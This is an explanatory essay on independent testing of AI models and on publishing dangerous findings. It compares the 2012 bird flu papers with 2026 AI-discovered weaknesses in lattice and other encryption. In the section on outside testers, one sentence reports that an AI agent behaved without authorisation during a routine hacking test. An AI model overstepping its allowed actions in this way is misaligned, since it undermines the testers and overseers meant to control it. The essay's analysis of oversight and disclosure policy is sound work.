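A company's motives matter less if someone independent can examine the model. Anthropic has embedded evaluators with "employee-like access" to its models from SecureBio, the consulting firm Accenture, and METR, which studies what AI systems can do by themselves. Outside testers normally get a few days or weeks with a model and see only what the developer shows them, so embedded evaluators should be able to spot more. But Johnson mentions no power for them to stop a release, and Amodei wrote that the delay might continue if Anthropic itself is "not satisfied" by January.

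Testers outside the company can also lose their access. AISI has usually tested leading models before release. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, reportedly without letting the institute test them first. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to wait until US officials had finished their own review. A senior official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI. Neither company had answered Kelly's questions when the story appeared.

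AISI can test a model after release, but early access matters because a warning before release can lead to a delay. After release, a warning can lead only to a repair or a withdrawal, both of which disrupt customers. AISI's finding about supply-chain attacks came after GPT-6 Astra's public release. The next day, OpenAI updated the model's system card to cover Dots, a set of always-on agents that run on Astra. The finding did not visibly slow OpenAI, which may have judged that its monitoring dealt with the problem.

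Giving testers a powerful model also creates another place where it can misbehave. AISI has reported unauthorised behaviour by an AI agent during a routine hacking test, and on 1 October it described changes to the security of its evaluations. Developers therefore have a reason to choose testers with good security, and perhaps to have them work on the developer's own systems, as Anthropic's embedded evaluators do.

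Unlike other outsiders, the US government showed in June that it could force a company to withdraw a model, but in the autumn it mostly relied on cooperation. Google voluntarily gave it early access to Argon, and the day before Google announced the model, technology executives signed an accord at the White House pledging to police the risks of their own AI systems, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*.

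Amodei has asked for stronger measures. In June he called for mandatory testing and government power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In November he suggested that a new law could let a federal body decide when a company must pause training.

Anthropic could give outsiders more influence without waiting for such a law. It could publish the results its misuse classifiers must achieve before the January decision, ask the embedded evaluators to report publicly whether the classifiers achieved them, and commit to extending the delay if they did not.

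## Publishing dangerous findings: bird flu in 2012 and cryptography in 2026

Nobody can recall a published scientific result the way Anthropic cut off every customer of two models within hours in June 2026. Readers have copies of the paper and remember what they read. A retraction warns them that the paper is unreliable but leaves the information with them. Open weights are just as hard to recall, but people need a file and suitable hardware to use them, while a researcher can simply remember a finding. Even a summary can help someone repeat the work, as OpenAI's description of GPT-2 helped students rebuild the model.

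Scientists and editors therefore have to judge a dangerous finding before they publish it, as they did with two bird flu papers in 2011 and 2012. AI companies did the same with several discoveries about encryption in late 2026.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams with funding from the US National Institutes of Health altered H5N1 bird flu viruses so that they could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. H5N1 rarely infects people, but nearly 60% of the roughly 600 patients the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed since 2003 had died. The true death rate is probably lower because doctors miss mild cases, but a strain that spread easily between people could still have caused a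 terrible pandemic.

Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to examine both. On 20 December 2011 the government announced that the board had unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board thought full publication was unjustified because misuse could do too much harm. It had no power to stop the journals, but their editors agreed to wait while officials looked for a way to give the full papers to scientists who needed them.

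### Why sharing with approved researchers failed

Someone would have had to choose the recipients, keep the full text secure and punish leaks, but no organisation had that job. H5N1 was circulating in countries such as Indonesia, Egypt and Vietnam, whose health officials needed the details at least as much as American officials did.

US law made it harder to share a secret version of the research with selected people. The public could request unclassified government documents under the Freedom of Information Act. Export rules exempt openly published research, but sending the secret version to foreigners might have required a licence.

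Secrecy also threatened cooperation between countries. Indonesia had stopped sharing its virus samples in 2007, complaining that foreign companies used them to make vaccines it could not afford, and WHO members had agreed on new sharing rules only in May 2011. Withholding results from the countries that had supplied the viruses could have restarted that dispute. Secrecy would also have been incomplete, because Fouchier had already described his work at a conference in Malta, and reviewers and others had copies of the manuscripts.

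In February 2012 the WHO brought 22 people to Geneva, including the two lead researchers, funders and journal representatives. They concluded that nobody could set up a system of restricted sharing soon enough, and favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

### Why the board changed its mind

The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions.

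The researchers had clarified how dangerous their viruses were. Ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air, for example, had not died from it. The board judged that the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse, and it heard new evidence that knowing the mutations could help officials monitor wild viruses. The government had also just issued a policy for reviewing such research at an earlier stage.

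The board's options had changed too. In December it could recommend redacting a paper, believing that officials would find a way to share the removed details. By March it knew that redaction would keep those details from health officials as well as from anyone who wanted to misuse them, so the reversal doesn't prove that the first recommendation was a mistake.

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Before publication, the Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence to send his revised paper abroad, much as US officials once required licences for encryption research.

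### Did the papers help public health?

Supporters said that laboratories could look for the same mutations in viruses from birds and patients, and prepare vaccines sooner if they found any. The experiments also countered some scientists' doubts that H5N1 could ever spread between mammals through the air. Stacey Schultz-Cherry and colleagues report in *Influenza Gain-of-Function Experiments* (2014) that this kind of research helped scientists assess viruses from Cambodia and prompted work on a matching vaccine. This shows that officials used the information, but not that it saved lives.

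Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani replied to such claims in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014). They argued that a mutation may behave differently in another strain, and that many countries test too few viruses, and test them too slowly, to give much warning. They also argued that scientists could develop vaccines through safer research.

They were most worried about accidents. From US records, they estimated that at least 0.2% of high-security laboratories would have a worker infected in any given year. At that rate, ten laboratories would have about an 18% chance (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰) of at least one infection over a decade, though it might not spread. Fouchier answered that his laboratory's extra precautions made the risk far lower. He had already done the experiments, so withholding his paper would not have removed that risk, but publishing it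 could encourage other laboratories to do similar experiments.

### Research pauses and US policy

In January 2012, 39 flu scientists, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in experiments of this kind, which ended up lasting about a year. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and H5N1 at federal laboratories, the US government paused new funding for research that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible. It lifted that pause in December 2017, when it introduced a review that such projects had to pass to get funding.

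US policy is now based on an executive order that President Trump signed on 5 May 2025. It ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research (work that makes a pathogen more harmful or transmissible) in China and other "countries of concern". It also suspended such funding in the US until officials wrote new rules. They had 120 days to do so and missed the deadline.

These policies mainly control which experiments the government pays for. Under a 1985 presidential directive, the government should classify basic research if the results need to be kept secret, and otherwise leave the results unrestricted. Reviewing a project before it starts avoids the problem the board faced in 2011, because there is no finding to leak yet. But reviewers have to guess what the project will discover, and may block useful work.

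### Anthropic's four papers on lattice cryptography

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results found by its unreleased Claude models. Companies and governments are adopting this kind of encryption because a large enough quantum computer could break the older RSA and elliptic-curve methods. Nobody has built such a computer, but spies can record encrypted messages today and read them later if one is built.

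A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. A typical system protects its secret by using small random errors to shift a point off the grid. To recover the secret, an attacker would have to work out where the point belongs, which is hard. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has adopted two widely used standards based on this idea. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or issued a software update. Both use structured lattices, whose repeating patterns make the systems faster but may also help an attacker.

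Anthropic's main paper describes a quantum algorithm that exploits those patterns. The algorithm is important because of how its running time grows with the size of the lattice. For a fixed number k of structured blocks, each of size n, the running time grows roughly as n raised to a multiple of log n, which is much slower than exponential growth. For example, doubling n from 256 to 512 takes an attack that needs 2ⁿ steps from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹² steps, but takes one that needs n^(log₂ n) steps only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹.

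The real attack needs far more computing than the second example, because the amount required also rises steeply with k. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and become stronger by adding blocks. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a 302-digit number, to break even the weakest versions. Older attacks would need vastly less computing but are still far beyond practical reach.

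The finding therefore adds no practical risk for now, but it weakens the long-term case for structured lattices, and CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack. Anthropic found no better attack using ordinary computers, and none on unstructured lattices, which are slower but offer fewer patterns to exploit. Otto (2026) writes in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the other three papers strengthened the case for unstructured lattices.

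### Who knew before publication

Anthropic gave drafts to the US government and several independent cryptographers on 16 November, two weeks before publishing. By 28 November *The Guardian* was reporting rumours of a major discovery about encryption. Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, then announced the review group but said it was independent of the company. The group's website listed 21 members but did not explain how the group would choose cases or whether it had any formal authority (Otto, 2026, *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*).

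The main paper's title leaked through Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive whom Anthropic had briefed. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *Now It Can Be Told* that Hoskinson posted a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the title so that he could later prove he had known it, and that someone then used AI models to guess titles until one matched.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had seen only the title, wrote that some of the main forms of post-quantum cryptography were not really post-quantum. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes his later update that the practical effect might depend strongly on whether anyone could reduce the overhead of extra blocks. The leak gave attackers nothing they could use, but it briefly made the result look more damaging than it was.

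CIRG advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources. It recommended the strongest available settings, combinations of methods based on different mathematics, and software that lets operators replace a weak method quickly. It also urged standards bodies to approve more varied alternatives. NIST had already chosen one, HQC, as a backup.

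On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's research and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It told organisations to adopt these standards faster, starting with high-risk systems, and said experts should urgently reconsider their projections in light of AI's progress.

Anthropic had published a more damaging result in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed signature system. No live product was at risk, so HAWK's designers could respond before anyone depended on it. Publication is much easier to defend at that stage than after millions of devices have adopted a system.

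### The discoveries nobody has published

On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies warned that AI companies had privately reported weaknesses in encryption already in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*), but the NSA told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their switch to post-quantum methods at once.

Many people assumed the warning was about Anthropic's lattice papers. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said it concerned a separate discovery, which was new and valid and affected other algorithms. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer. He expected only states to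 be able to exploit the weakness, and told the public not to worry about their bank accounts.

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed on 5 December that each had found cryptographic weaknesses while testing unreleased models. Both companies had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

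Officials have not named the affected algorithms, but outsiders quickly began guessing which they were. In its guidance, the NSA told operators to remove several methods it does not currently approve for classified systems, including some that secure websites and cryptocurrencies. It allowed larger versions of older methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. Valsorda (2026) inferred from this in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. The NSA did not state this in its guidance, and no official has confirmed it.

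Soghoian (2026) argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that this partial secrecy is causing panic. He fears that organisations will rush to replace their encryption without enough testing and take important systems offline. He also believes that the experts who know the details have had to promise secrecy.

It is reasonable to keep the attack methods secret while people replace the affected encryption, but harder to justify withholding the names of the algorithms. Although confirming the names would show attackers where to look, a foreign intelligence agency can read the NSA's guidance as closely as Valsorda did. A small company without a cryptographer is more likely to have to guess which of its systems to fix first.

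### A pause in research

The NSA may also want to control what researchers look for. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on unnamed sources, reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI research on cryptography at the agency's request. The NSA was reportedly considering security clearances for people doing sensitive work and a "first look" at important findings. The agency disputed the reports on 8 December and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

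OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide how companies did this work and who saw the results. Seeing results early could help officials warn the operators of vital systems before a weakness became public. But the NSA, which also breaks other countries' encryption, would learn of the weakness before most of the people at risk, and could be tempted to keep it for its own use, as it did with EternalBlue.

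Critics of a pause say that foreign researchers will continue anyway. A Reuters source said Anthropic had lost nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right and Chinese laboratories are searching for the same weaknesses, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the lead. Clearances could also shut foreign cryptographers out of their own work.

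The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) makes a broader case for continuing in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, arguing that stress-testing cryptography strengthens it. People trust an encryption system because many experts have tried and failed to break it, so a pause makes it harder to tell whether the replacement systems are sound. This matters most now, when organisations are hurrying to adopt them. A short pause to secure the laboratories against theft would be easier to justify than an open-ended one.

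### What made some warnings easier to act on

| | Bird flu papers | Lattice papers | Unpublished discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | A government advisory board of outside experts | Independent cryptographers, several of whom Anthropic briefed early | US and British agencies, and experts reportedly bound to secrecy |
| Time | 101 days between the board's two recommendations | 14 days before publication | Unknown, because the companies will not give exact dates |
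| Middle option | Redacted papers, with full versions for approved researchers | Confidential drafts followed by full publication | A public warning without the methods |
| Did it work? | No | Yes, despite the leaked title | Partly, because a replacement exists but the public does not know what is affected |

None of the reviewers was completely detached. The government that appointed the bird flu board had also funded the research, and Michael Osterholm, who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that the March meeting favoured the other side. But the public at least knew that six members had disagreed. The review group for the lattice papers published no vote. Anyone can now check the mathematics, but outsiders cannot check how hard Anthropic searched for other attacks before reporting that it had found none. CIRG therefore asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which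 systems resisted and how much effort they spent.

Outsiders can examine much less of the unpublished discoveries. The NSA's warning is still credible, partly because it runs against the agency's interest in reading other people's messages. Whitehouse's confirmation adds some support, but the NCSC learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels.

Two weeks was enough for the lattice papers because a proof is either valid or not, and Anthropic had also checked its proofs by computer. The bird flu board had to judge whether someone would misuse a paper and how many people might die, and more time did little to settle either question.

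The biggest difference was that defenders needed the dangerous details for bird flu but not for cryptography. A laboratory looking for the bird flu mutations has to know what they are, so redacting them removed much of the benefit of publication along with the risk. A website's operator can switch to ML-KEM without knowing how anyone would break the old system. Most people do not have to make the switch themselves. According to Martin, Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and that automatic updates will bring it to people who use reputable services.

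Other systems will take longer. The NCSC called for urgent action but kept its existing timetable, under which British organisations should move their most important systems by the end of 2030. A US order from June sets deadlines of 2030 for key exchange and 2031 for signatures on important government systems. Switching also protects only future messages. If someone has already recorded a message and later learns how to break its encryption, nobody can make it secret again.

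Soghoian proposes that the government brief independent cryptographers and let them speak publicly, with NIST rather than the NSA as its main spokesman. The cryptographers could name the affected algorithms and say how urgently each needs replacing without describing the attacks. That would give the small company most of what it needs, and the government could still decide later whether to publish the rest.
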